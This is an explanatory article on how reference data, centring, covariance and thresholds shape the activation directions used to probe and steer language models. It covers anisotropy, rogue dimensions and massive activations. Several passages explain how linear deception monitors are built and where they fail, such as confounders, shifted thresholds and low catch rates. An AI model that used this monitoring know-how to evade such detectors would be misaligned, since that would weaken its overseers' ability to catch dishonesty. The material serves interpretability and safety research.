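# How reference data shape the directions used to monitor and steer language models

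## Activations, directions and the data they are measured against

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, passes those lists through a stack of layers, and converts the last of them into a prediction of the next word. Many safety methods work on the intermediate lists. A researcher looks for a pattern of numbers that accompanies some concept, such as dishonesty or refusal, and then monitors, strengthens or removes that pattern. To find the pattern for dishonesty, the researcher compares dishonest answers with other text, such as honest answers to the same questions, ordinary chat or a random sample of the web. This other text is the reference data, a sample from some wider reference distribution.

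### Activations and the residual stream

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, called an activation. Researchers often average these vectors over a text, or over its last few tokens, and call the average an activation too. Even in models that are not large, each vector contains thousands of numbers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports 3,584 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B.

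Most methods take their activations from the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a running sum. It starts as the token's embedding $e$, a vector that the model looks up for that token. Each layer computes an output $o_k$ from the sum so far and adds it back, so that after layer $\ell$ the stream holds

$$x_\ell = e + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_\ell .$$

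Information in the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on running detectors inside live models, describes the stream as the standard place to take readings. It is also a natural place to intervene by adding a vector, since every layer does the same kind of addition.

Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space containing the sum, along with the matrices that connect the layers to it, without changing the model's behavior. In principle, then, no single coordinate is special, and a concept could lie along any combination of coordinates.

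### Concepts as directions

A direction is a vector in activation space that a researcher takes to stand for a concept or behaviour. The linear representation hypothesis is that models encode concepts this way. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises it as a sum, $h = \sum_i c_i$, where $h$ is the activation and each $c_i$ is the vector for one concept in the text. The classic evidence is that in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", which suggests that the same vector leads from female to male in both pairs. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version fails because language models arrange some features differently, such as the days of the week, which form a circle. The weak version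 is well supported but so loose that hardly anything could refute it. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a specified model, place in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. Their best example is a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello, where linear probes reached 62–75% accuracy when classifying stones as black or white, but 99% when classifying them as "mine" or "yours".

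### The arithmetic, in two dimensions

Suppose activations had two coordinates instead of thousands. Four honest answers have activations (8, 1), (12, 1), (8, 3) and (12, 3). Four dishonest answers have activations (10, 2), (14, 2), (10, 4) and (14, 4). These made-up numbers are enough to define every term below.

Averaging each coordinate separately gives a mean of (10, 2) for the honest answers and (12, 3) for the dishonest ones. Subtracting the honest mean from the dishonest mean gives (2, 1). This difference in means is the simplest direction in use.

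The covariance matrix describes how much activations vary along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. Every honest answer lies 2 away from the mean on the first coordinate (variance 4) and 1 away on the second (variance 1). The two deviations are uncorrelated, so the matrix has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The dishonest group has the same covariance matrix.

The projection of an activation $x$ onto a direction $d$ is the part of $x$ that lies along $d$, namely $\frac{x \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d$. The dot product $x \cdot d$ multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. For $x$ = (14, 2) and $d$ = (2, 1), the dot product is 30 and the squared length of $d$ is 5, so the projection is 6 × (2, 1) = (12, 6). The remainder, (2, −4), is at right angles to $d$.

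Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles; (2, 1) and (0, 2) score 0.45. The honest and dishonest means, (10, 2) and (12, 3), score 0.999, because both contain the same large offset, meaning the non-zero average that activations share whatever the text. (Real models show this too, under the name anisotropy.)

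AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If the score is the dot product with (2, 1), the honest answers score 17, 19, 25 and 27, and the dishonest ones score 22, 24, 30 and 32. The dishonest answer scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs of one honest and one dishonest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75.

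### Probes, steering and erasure

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and returns a score. A linear probe computes

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $w$ is its direction and $b$ a constant. There are several ways to get $w$. Logistic regression adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the labels of the training examples become as probable as possible, while Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, simply set $w$ to the mean activation of true statements minus the mean of false ones. Probing began as a way of diagnosing what a frozen model encodes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts how researchers later turned the same tool into a safety monitor, attractive because it reuses numbers the model has computed already and needs no second language model to go through the text.

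Steering changes the activation while the model runs. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, give the usual form,

$$x \to x + \alpha d,$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength. In the toy example, $d$ = (2, 1) and $\alpha = 1$ move the average honest answer exactly onto the average dishonest one, and $\alpha = -1$ does the reverse. There is a small theorem behind this choice of $d$. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider contrast pairs, each with one activation $h_+$ that shows the behaviour and a matched one $h_-$ that doesn't, and look for the single vector $v$ that minimises the expected squared error $\mathbb{E}\lVert h_+ - h_- - v \rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $v = \mathbb{E}[h_+ - h_-]$, the difference in means. The guarantee covers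 the distribution that produced the pairs and no other. It also concerns distance in activation space, which is a different thing from the behaviour of the model.

Concept erasure aims to change activations so that a linear predictor can no longer recover the concept. The simplest recipe, which appears in the survey by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, subtracts the projection:

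$$x \to x - \frac{x \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d .$$

Applying it to the toy data with $d$ = (2, 1) moves both group means to (1.2, −2.4). Equal means are the goal. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean, which is equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the label. It also derives the erasure that changes the activations least, which requires knowing their covariance. The guarantee covers only linear predictors, so a nonlinear one may still recover the concept, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) stresses.

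### Where the reference data enter

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, build a detector of dishonest answers from about 200 short factual statements. They feed each statement to the model as if it were the model's own answer, once with an instruction to play an honest person and once with an instruction to play a deceptive one. They drop the last five tokens, so that one statement breaks off around "The blue whale is the", before anything true or false appears. Then they average the residual-stream activations over the remaining tokens, standardise them, and fit a logistic regression to predict which instruction the model received. The deceptive runs are the target examples. Everything else about the detector depends on reference data, which are used at four points.

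One is the mean that the researcher subtracts. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, model each activation in the target set as

$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i,$$

where $f$ is the behaviour's direction, $b$ (a vector this time) is the offset and $v_i$ is noise that averages out. The mean of the target activations therefore tends to $\alpha f + b$, and recovering $f$ requires an estimate of $b$, which they take from a sample of general training text. Without that step, a "dishonesty direction" built from dishonest answers alone would mostly be offset. For a detector with two labelled groups, the subtraction does less than one might expect. Since $w \cdot (x - m) + b = w \cdot x + (b - w \cdot m)$, taking the same mean $m$ from every activation only changes the constant. The direction survives, but all scores shift if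 $m$ came from the wrong kind of text.

The covariance sets the scale. A second version of Marks and Tegmark's probe replaces $w$ with $\Sigma^{-1} w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations around their own group's mean. In the toy example, this divides the first coordinate by 4 and turns (2, 1) into (0.5, 1). The detector now gives more weight to the coordinate with the lower variance, and its AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.81 (counting ties as half). If the covariance came from other text, with variances of 1 and 4, the same two groups of answers would yield (2, 0.25), which gives far more weight to the first coordinate. Standardising, as Natarajan and colleagues do, is a milder form of this rescaling. It gives every coordinate unit variance but ignores how coordinates vary together, whereas whitening accounts for both. Standardising can still change a probe's direction when the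 logistic regression penalises large weights, as theirs does, because the penalty applies to the weights on the rescaled coordinates.

The researcher also chooses which examples to contrast with the target. Natarajan and colleagues use the same statements under the honest instruction. Holding the statement fixed rules out differences of topic and wording in the answer, but the instruction still differs, and $w$ will pick up whatever that difference changes in the model, whether it is an intention to deceive or just playing a shadier character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares eight existing linear probes for truth, lies and deception and finds that they differ mainly in the composition of their training data. It also lists properties that tend to accompany truth in such data. For example, an honest answer is usually the more likely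 text under the model's own probabilities, and it usually complies with what the model was trained to do. Each is a potential confounder, a property that varies together with the target concept. When no matched examples exist, a common fallback, described in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), is to subtract the mean of the full dataset from the mean of the target examples, so that choosing the contrast and choosing the mean to subtract are the same decision.

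The last step is to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute run a similar detector on completions from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, and set the threshold so that 1% of those completions would trigger it. This step uses no examples of lying. In the toy case, a threshold just above 27, the highest honest score, catches two of the four dishonest answers. A threshold based on chattier text with scores up to 31 would catch only one, though the direction and the AUROC on the original eight answers would not change. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, so it can be high even when the detector performs poorly at the threshold in use. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a deployed classifier with an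 AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### The question

Keep the target examples and replace the reference data. Does the direction change, and does the intervention then do something else?

For the difference in means, the first half has an exact answer on paper. Write $\mu_T$ for the target mean and $\mu_R$ for the reference mean, so that $d_R = \mu_T - \mu_R$. With new reference data $R'$,

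$$d_{R'} = d_R + (\mu_R - \mu_{R'}).$$

Changing the reference set shifts the direction by the difference between the two reference means. If that difference is small relative to $d_R$, the direction changes little. If it is large, the new direction may reflect the change of reference more than the concept. In the toy example, replacing the honest answers with other text whose mean is (12, 1) changes the direction from (2, 1) to (0, 2), a turn of 63 degrees, even though the dishonest answers stay the same. Two dissimilar reference sets with the same mean give the same direction, although logistic regression could give a different direction for each. Using the raw mean of the target examples still involves a choice of reference, because it is equivalent to subtracting the zero vector.

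Only measurement can show how large the gap is in a real model, with the reference sets people use, and how it affects monitoring and steering. Steering with (0, 2) leaves the first coordinate unchanged, and erasing (0, 2) leaves that coordinate's share of the difference in place. Whether this affects the model's answers depends on what its later layers compute from the first coordinate. A rotated direction might still rank the same answers in the same order, and an unrotated direction can flag different answers if its threshold moves. Success at one job doesn't guarantee success at another, which is why Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, test each direction both as a detector of a behaviour and as a vector that pushes the model towards it.

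## Anisotropy and rogue dimensions

The honest and dishonest means in the toy example had a cosine similarity of 0.999 because they shared a large offset. Real models have such an offset too, and in many of them most of it comes from a few coordinates on a few tokens. If a researcher doesn't know this, their estimate of a mean or covariance can mostly reflect those few values.

### The average cosine similarity

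The standard measure of anisotropy comes from Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* Draw two word occurrences $x$ and $y$ at random from a corpus, take their activations $f_\ell(x)$ and $f_\ell(y)$ at layer $\ell$, and average the cosine similarity over many such pairs:

$$A_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\cos\big(f_\ell(x), f_\ell(y)\big)\right].$$

In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the average cosine similarity between random words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in layer 12, the last, where the vectors for two unrelated words pointed in nearly the same direction. Ethayarajh used this average as a baseline, because a similarity of 0.95 between two uses of the same word is high if random words score 0 but low if they score 0.99.

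The expected similarity is an average over a corpus, so it depends on the corpus chosen. Ethayarajh drew words from sentences written for semantic-similarity tests and excluded words that appeared in fewer than five contexts. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, sampled 128-token passages from Wikipedia and got 0.885 for GPT-2's last layer. They also found that in layers 2 to 11, the first tokens of different passages had an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens in other positions. First tokens make up a larger share of a corpus of short sentences than of a corpus of long passages, and this difference alone can change the measured average.

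It helps to rewrite the measure. Scale every activation to length 1. For independent draws, the average dot product then equals the dot product of the averages, so

$$A_\ell = \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{f_\ell(x)}{\lVert f_\ell(x)\rVert}\right] \right\rVert^2 ,$$

the squared length of the average unit vector. A non-zero mean is a related but different thing, because long activations count for more in the raw mean. One enormous activation can drag the mean a long way and hardly change $A_\ell$.

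Variance can be very unequal across coordinates without producing a high average cosine similarity. If the vectors (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) occur in equal numbers, the first coordinate accounts for 99% of the variance, yet the average cosine similarity is exactly 0. The average can also be high without any very large coordinate. If each of 1,000 independent coordinates has mean 1 and variance 1, random pairs of vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, and every coordinate contributes equally.

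(The word itself is slippery. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, use "anisotropy" for the share of total squared magnitude that lies along the single strongest direction. By that measure the four activations above score 99%, not 0.)

### Splitting the similarity by coordinate

Timkey and van Schijndel asked which coordinates produce the high scores. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate,

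$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

so one can average each term over many pairs and read off how much each coordinate contributes to the anisotropy. For $u$ = (10, 1, 0) and $v$ = (10, 0, 1), the dot product is 100 and both lengths are √101, which gives a similarity of 0.99. The first coordinate contributes all of it. Drop that coordinate and the vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 1), with similarity 0.

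Timkey and van Schijndel ran this on 500,000 token pairs in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, each with 768 coordinates. The results were close to the toy case. One coordinate accounted for 99.6% of the average similarity in layer 11 of XLNet, and three accounted for 97% in GPT-2's last layer. The older word2vec vectors, which assign each word one vector regardless of context, had an average similarity of only 0.13, and no coordinate accounted for more than about 3% of it. Timkey and van Schijndel called the dominant coordinates rogue dimensions. The most extreme one, in XLNet's last layer, averaged 180, while the other coordinates averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

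A coordinate that is large but constant would raise every similarity by about the same amount and leave the ranking of pairs unchanged. To check for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate, recomputed the similarities and correlated them with the originals. In BERT's layer 11, the new similarities explained under 5% of the variance in the old ones, so most of the pairs that had looked most alike no longer did. In GPT-2's last layer, the new similarities explained 82% of the variance after one coordinate was removed and 23% after three were.

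Elhage and colleagues point out that one could, in principle, rotate the residual stream without changing the model, but training evidently leaves some coordinates special.

*All Bark and No Bite* corrects for rogue dimensions by standardising, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean over a corpus and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel then compared the models' word similarities with human ratings from four datasets. Standardising improved agreement in nearly every layer of every model, with exceptions only in early layers of BERT. The last layers had seemed to lose information about word meaning, but after standardising they matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions had high variance as well as a large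 mean.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

Later models have a more extreme version of this, confined to a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found single numbers in the residual stream thousands of times larger than the rest. ("Activation" here means one number, not a whole vector.) They count a value as massive if it is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. Of the roughly 40,000 numbers at one layer for a short text, at most four qualified, always on the same two coordinates.

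The tokens that carry them also tend to be attention sinks. In an attention layer, each token takes in information from itself and earlier tokens, in proportions that add up to 1. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning. It is usually the first token, often a beginning-of-sequence marker (BOS) that the software puts in front of every text.

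*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how the first token gets its huge activation values. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear map to it whatever the rest of the text contains. That map pushes its activation towards a trigger direction. An early feed-forward block, whose response grows roughly with the square of the component along that direction, then writes enormous values into a few coordinates. These values stay in the residual stream until a late block cancels them by writing their opposite. In the 64-block Llama 2 7B, block 4 writes the values and block 62 cancels them. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when placed first.

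Researchers disagree about the details of this account. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report that one of its approximations, which treats the block's activation function as nearly the identity, holds in only one of the six models they examined. They argue that a single input coordinate triggers the massive activations. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is coordinate 894, whose value in one example was 8.8 on the first token and near or below 1 on the others. When they fed the block random numbers, it produced massive activations if they moved the largest number into coordinate 894, but not if they moved it into other coordinates.

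On either account, the huge values depend much more on the token's position than on its meaning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that after the early block, the tokens that carry these values have pairwise cosine similarities close to 1.

The tokens with massive activations vary by model, which matters to anyone planning to filter them out. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only on the first token. In LLaMA2-7B they also found them on the first full stop or line break, and in LLaMA2-70B and Mistral-7B on words like "and" and "of" as well. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that when the input starts with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, massive activations can appear on that token instead of the first delimiter. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found that several Gemma models had massive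 activations only when a BOS token was present, while Gemma-3-4B and Falcon-7B had them on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold". *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the token with the largest values changes more often from one layer to the next in newer hybrid models, which replace most attention layers with a linear kind that needs less compute.

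### How much variance one direction holds

A single huge token is enough to dominate a whole text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove this with a short argument. Stack the activations of a text as rows of a matrix $X$, and let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's activation and $R$ the sum of squared lengths of all the others. The squared top singular value $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest sum of squared projections that any one direction can achieve, so it is at least what the first token's own direction achieves:

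$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R ,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the other activations line up with the first. Suppose a text has 128 tokens, the first of length 1,000 and the rest of length 10. Then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 12,700, and even with $\alpha = 0$ one direction holds at least 98.7% of the total. In Pythia-410M the bound was nearly exact in the middle layers.

This total includes the offset. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, subtracted the mean first and then measured the share of variance along the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. In the middle layers, on Wikipedia text, this share was 99.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, 97% for GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, 78% for Gemma-2-2B and 70% for Gemma-2-9B. In Pythia-1.4B, it fell from over 90% in the middle layers to 11% at the final layer.

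Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, got a different result for Llama. They counted how many principal components it takes to explain between 50% and 95% of the variance. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few components sufficed, but Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2 showed no such collapse. The largest activation value they saw was about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The two studies probably disagree about Llama because they sampled different tokens. Li and Subramani took activations only at words in sentences, which would miss a BOS token, while Delisle and Tan kept special tokens. When Delisle and Tan dropped the first position, the concentration of variance they measured in Llama fell from 97% to 3%.

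A dominant component also distorts any score based on variance. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, these explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained, about 890 times the unexplained share of the total. If the first component's share of the variance is $w_1$ and the autoencoder rebuilds that component almost perfectly, the overall score understates the error on the remaining components by a factor of about $1/(1-w_1)$.

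It is less clear whether concentration harms steering. Li and Subramani report weaker steering in the compressed layers, even where probes stay accurate, but they counted steering as successful when it flipped a probe's prediction, not when it changed the model's text. The one sudden drop in steering they describe in detail is in DeBERTa-v3-Large, which compresses gradually.

### Noise, or something the model uses?

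Timkey and van Schijndel saw rogue dimensions mainly as an obstacle to measurement, and supported this view with an ablation. They set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the model's predicted word probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, reached a different conclusion after studying eight newer models. They counted a last-layer coordinate as an outlier if its median size over 50,000 passages fell in the top 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers among several thousand coordinates. Zeroing them all cut next-token accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B, while zeroing the same number of random coordinates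 never lowered it by more than 0.1 points. When the researchers kept only the outliers, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. The outliers seem to push the model towards common words, a sensible default that the other coordinates override when the context calls for a rarer word. In Gemma-9B and OPT-13B, however, zeroing the outliers lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

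The two studies conflict less than their titles do, because one removed single coordinates from small models while the other removed whole groups of coordinates from models of around ten billion parameters. They also selected coordinates by different rules, and a coordinate can dominate cosine similarity without affecting the output much.

The evidence is more dramatic for massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, and the model's average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead replaced the four values with their averages over 100 other texts, accuracy was 68.94%. Owen and colleagues repeated both interventions on many more models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text with a BOS token present. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

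| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models collapse. But the last column hardly changes in any of them, which largely settles the argument. Many models depend on the number being present, but its exact value carries almost no information about the text. A monitor that ignores it probably loses little. An intervention that changes it, by steering or erasing along a direction with a large component on that coordinate, may break the model for reasons unrelated to the concept.

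A trained model may rely on features that aren't needed to train a good model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and added a second normalisation step after each block. The largest value fell from 3,818 to 520, perplexity improved slightly (from 10.1 to 9.8), and attention sinks remained about as common. The severity of this problem for researchers therefore depends partly on design choices that the model's developers made before training.

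### First tokens in the reference data

Let a share $p$ of the tokens in the reference data carry massive activations, and let $\delta$ be the difference between their mean and the mean $\mu_0$ of the ordinary tokens. The overall mean and covariance are

$$\mu = \mu_0 + p\,\delta, \qquad \Sigma = (1-p)\,\Sigma_0 + p\,\Sigma_1 + p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top ,$$

where $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariances within the ordinary and the massive tokens. Take one such token in every 128, with a value of 2,500 on one coordinate, about what LLaMA2-7B has. The mean on that coordinate moves by 19.5, in a model whose typical values are below 1. The last term adds a variance of about 48,400. If 4,096 coordinates otherwise have a variance of 0.3 each, they add up to about 1,200, so fewer than 1% of the tokens account for 97.5% of the variance.

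Standardising with these figures does something odd to ordinary tokens. It divides the affected coordinate by about 220, so whatever real variation they had on it all but disappears. (Whitening inherits the same problem.)

Averaging activations over whole texts can also distort the difference in means. The first token adds 2,500 divided by the number of tokens to a text's average on one coordinate. If the dishonest answers have 20 tokens and the honest ones 25, it adds 125 and 100, and the gap of 25 is likely to be much larger than any difference related to honesty. The resulting direction would mostly measure length. The first tokens cancel when the texts are equally long, and a method that reads only the last few tokens mostly avoids them.

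Dropping the first position fixed the problem in Llama-3.1-8B, reducing the first component's share to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that the share stayed at 99.7%, presumably because later tokens carry massive activations too. The fix could also fail if the BOS token is left out, because the first delimiter may then carry massive activations, as *House of Cards* found, and these would remain in the data.

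Filtering activations by length is safer than filtering them by token position. On Qwen models for which others had released sparse autoencoders, Delisle and Tan removed every activation longer than 5, 10 or 20 times the median length. Each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the activations at the layers they tested, and the distortion in the variance scores almost vanished. Researchers also have to apply the same filter when they use a detector. If its reference mean leaves out first tokens but it later averages over them, its scores will be meaningless.

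## Centring: which mean is subtracted

Even after filtering out massive activations, researchers have to choose which texts to average over, because a language model computes a new activation for every token of every text. Word vectors such as word2vec's left little choice, because the vocabulary is fixed. In 2018 Mu and Viswanath subtracted the mean from such vectors, removed the dominant directions that remained, and got better results on downstream tasks. Their work directly inspired the mean-centring of Jorgensen and colleagues.

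### What the derivation assumes

Jorgensen and colleagues model a target activation as the behaviour's direction $f$ times a strength $\alpha$, plus an offset $b$ and noise. Subtracting the mean of general training text then isolates $f$ only if three conditions hold. First, the offset must be the same in all text, so a news article and a chat transcript must share one $b$. Second, the noise must average to zero, but anything the target examples all share besides the behaviour remains in their mean. In the genre experiments below, for instance, GPT-3.5 wrote every story in at most ten lines, so averaging 200 of them does not remove the features common to short GPT-3.5 stories. Third, and most importantly, the reference mean must equal $b$ and contain nothing else, but any real sample of text has its own topics, formats and style.

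To see what happens when these assumptions fail, write $s$ for whatever else the target examples share, $r$ for whatever the reference texts share, and $\alpha'$ for the average strength of the behaviour in the reference texts. Then

$$\mu_T - \mu_R = (\alpha - \alpha')\,f + (s - r).$$

A reference that contains some of the behaviour only shortens the direction, but one that contains more of it than the target does reverses the direction. The term $s - r$ is a bigger problem because it usually rotates the direction. It is zero when the reference texts resemble the target examples in everything except the behaviour.

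Suppose the target mean is (10, 1) and the feature is (0, 1), so that the offset is (10, 0).

| Reference mean | Resulting direction | Cosine with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), no centring | (10, 1) | 0.10 |
| (10, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (10.5, 0) | (−0.5, 1) | 0.89 |
| (10, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 1 |
| (10, 2) | (0, −1) | −1 |

Replacing the reference mean $\mu_R = (10, 0)$ with $\mu_{R'} = (10.5, 0)$ adds $\mu_R - \mu_{R'} = (-0.5, 0)$ to the direction, and every later effect of the swap comes from this added vector. A detector's score for an activation $x$ changes by $x \cdot (\mu_R - \mu_{R'})$, and steering at strength $\alpha$ adds an extra $\alpha(\mu_R - \mu_{R'})$ to every activation.

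An error of length $\varepsilon$ at right angles to a feature of length $\alpha$ gives a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1 + (\varepsilon/\alpha)^2}$. The cosine therefore depends on the size of the error relative to the feature, which may be tiny next to the offset. In the table, a 5% error in an offset of 10 lowered the cosine only slightly, but a 5% error in an offset of 100 would lower it to 0.20.

### What centring did in the experiments

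Jorgensen and colleagues used 200 texts of under 500 tokens, from a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, as their reference. They computed vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL, and listed the vocabulary tokens with the largest dot product with each vector. Without centring, the top five tokens at layer 29 were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", the science fiction list included "interstellar", and the sports list included "victorious" and "triumph".

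At layer 1, the tokens that scored lowest on the centred fantasy vector included "Advertisement" and "News", and those for science fiction included "Reuters", "Opinion" and "votes". These words are typical of web pages, the source of the reference data. The centred vectors seem to point away from web text as well as towards a genre, as expected from the $-r$ term.

In an experiment on reducing toxicity, GPT-2 Small was given the first halves of toxic comments and steered as it completed them. A centred vector made from loving paragraphs gave less toxic and more positive text than the same vector without centring. It also did better than an older method that subtracts the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love". A centred vector made from ordinary non-toxic comments reduced toxicity without making the text much more positive, so the choice of target data mattered too. The steering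 strengths were chosen to minimise measured toxicity, with no penalty for bad prose, so the text could read badly, as in one continuation that includes "I LOVE ME SO I LOVE LOVE".

Their clearest results are for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. A function vector is the average activation over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding it while the model reads "England:" should make the model produce "London". At layer 15, average accuracy over six tasks was 45.7% with centring and 29.2% without. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French.

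Jorgensen and colleagues report that centring did not help at every layer. They had expected the largest gains where anisotropy was strongest, but changes in anisotropy from layer to layer did not predict the gains. This is less surprising given the formula above, because the gain depends on how closely the reference mean matches the offset of the prompts in use, which average cosine similarity does not measure.

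Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, repeated the comparison on GPT-J with the same 200 reference texts. They also tested a different intervention, the conceptor, which is a matrix that multiplies the activation and preserves it mainly along directions in which the target activations are large. The table gives each method's accuracy at its best layer and settings.

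| Task | Addition | Addition, centred | Conceptor | Conceptor, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| Capitalising | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Present to past | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% | 91.9% |

Centring doubled the accuracy of addition on the capitals task but raised that of conceptors by less than four points. This is probably because adding an uncentred vector adds the offset again, whereas a conceptor only rescales the offset already there. At a strength of 2, which was enough for peak accuracy in GPT-J, addition leaves an activation with roughly three times its normal offset, and the task vector is small by comparison.

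### Candidate references

These experiments compare web text with no reference at all. Other researchers subtract quite different means.

| Reference | What it cancels | What it leaves in the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The offset common to most text | The format and style of the target examples, minus those of web text |
| Chat-formatted prompts | The chat template and the wording around the target, too | Whatever sets the target words or requests apart from the baseline ones |
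| A neutral class | Everything that prompts for the task share | Anything else that distinguishes neutral examples, such as blander wording |
| The opposite class | Everything the two classes share | More of one class mixed with less of the other |
| Average of many class means | Everything the classes share, including a general feature such as "emotional" | How a class differs from the others on that particular list |

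*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) builds concept vectors in Gemma3-27B from the prompt "Tell me about", followed by a word, inside the model's chat template. It takes the activation at the last token and subtracts the mean activation for 100 common nouns in the same prompt. This removes the shared contribution of the template, the request and the token position. The resulting vectors had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.03, which suggests that little shared offset remained, because an offset common to all of them would make them more similar.

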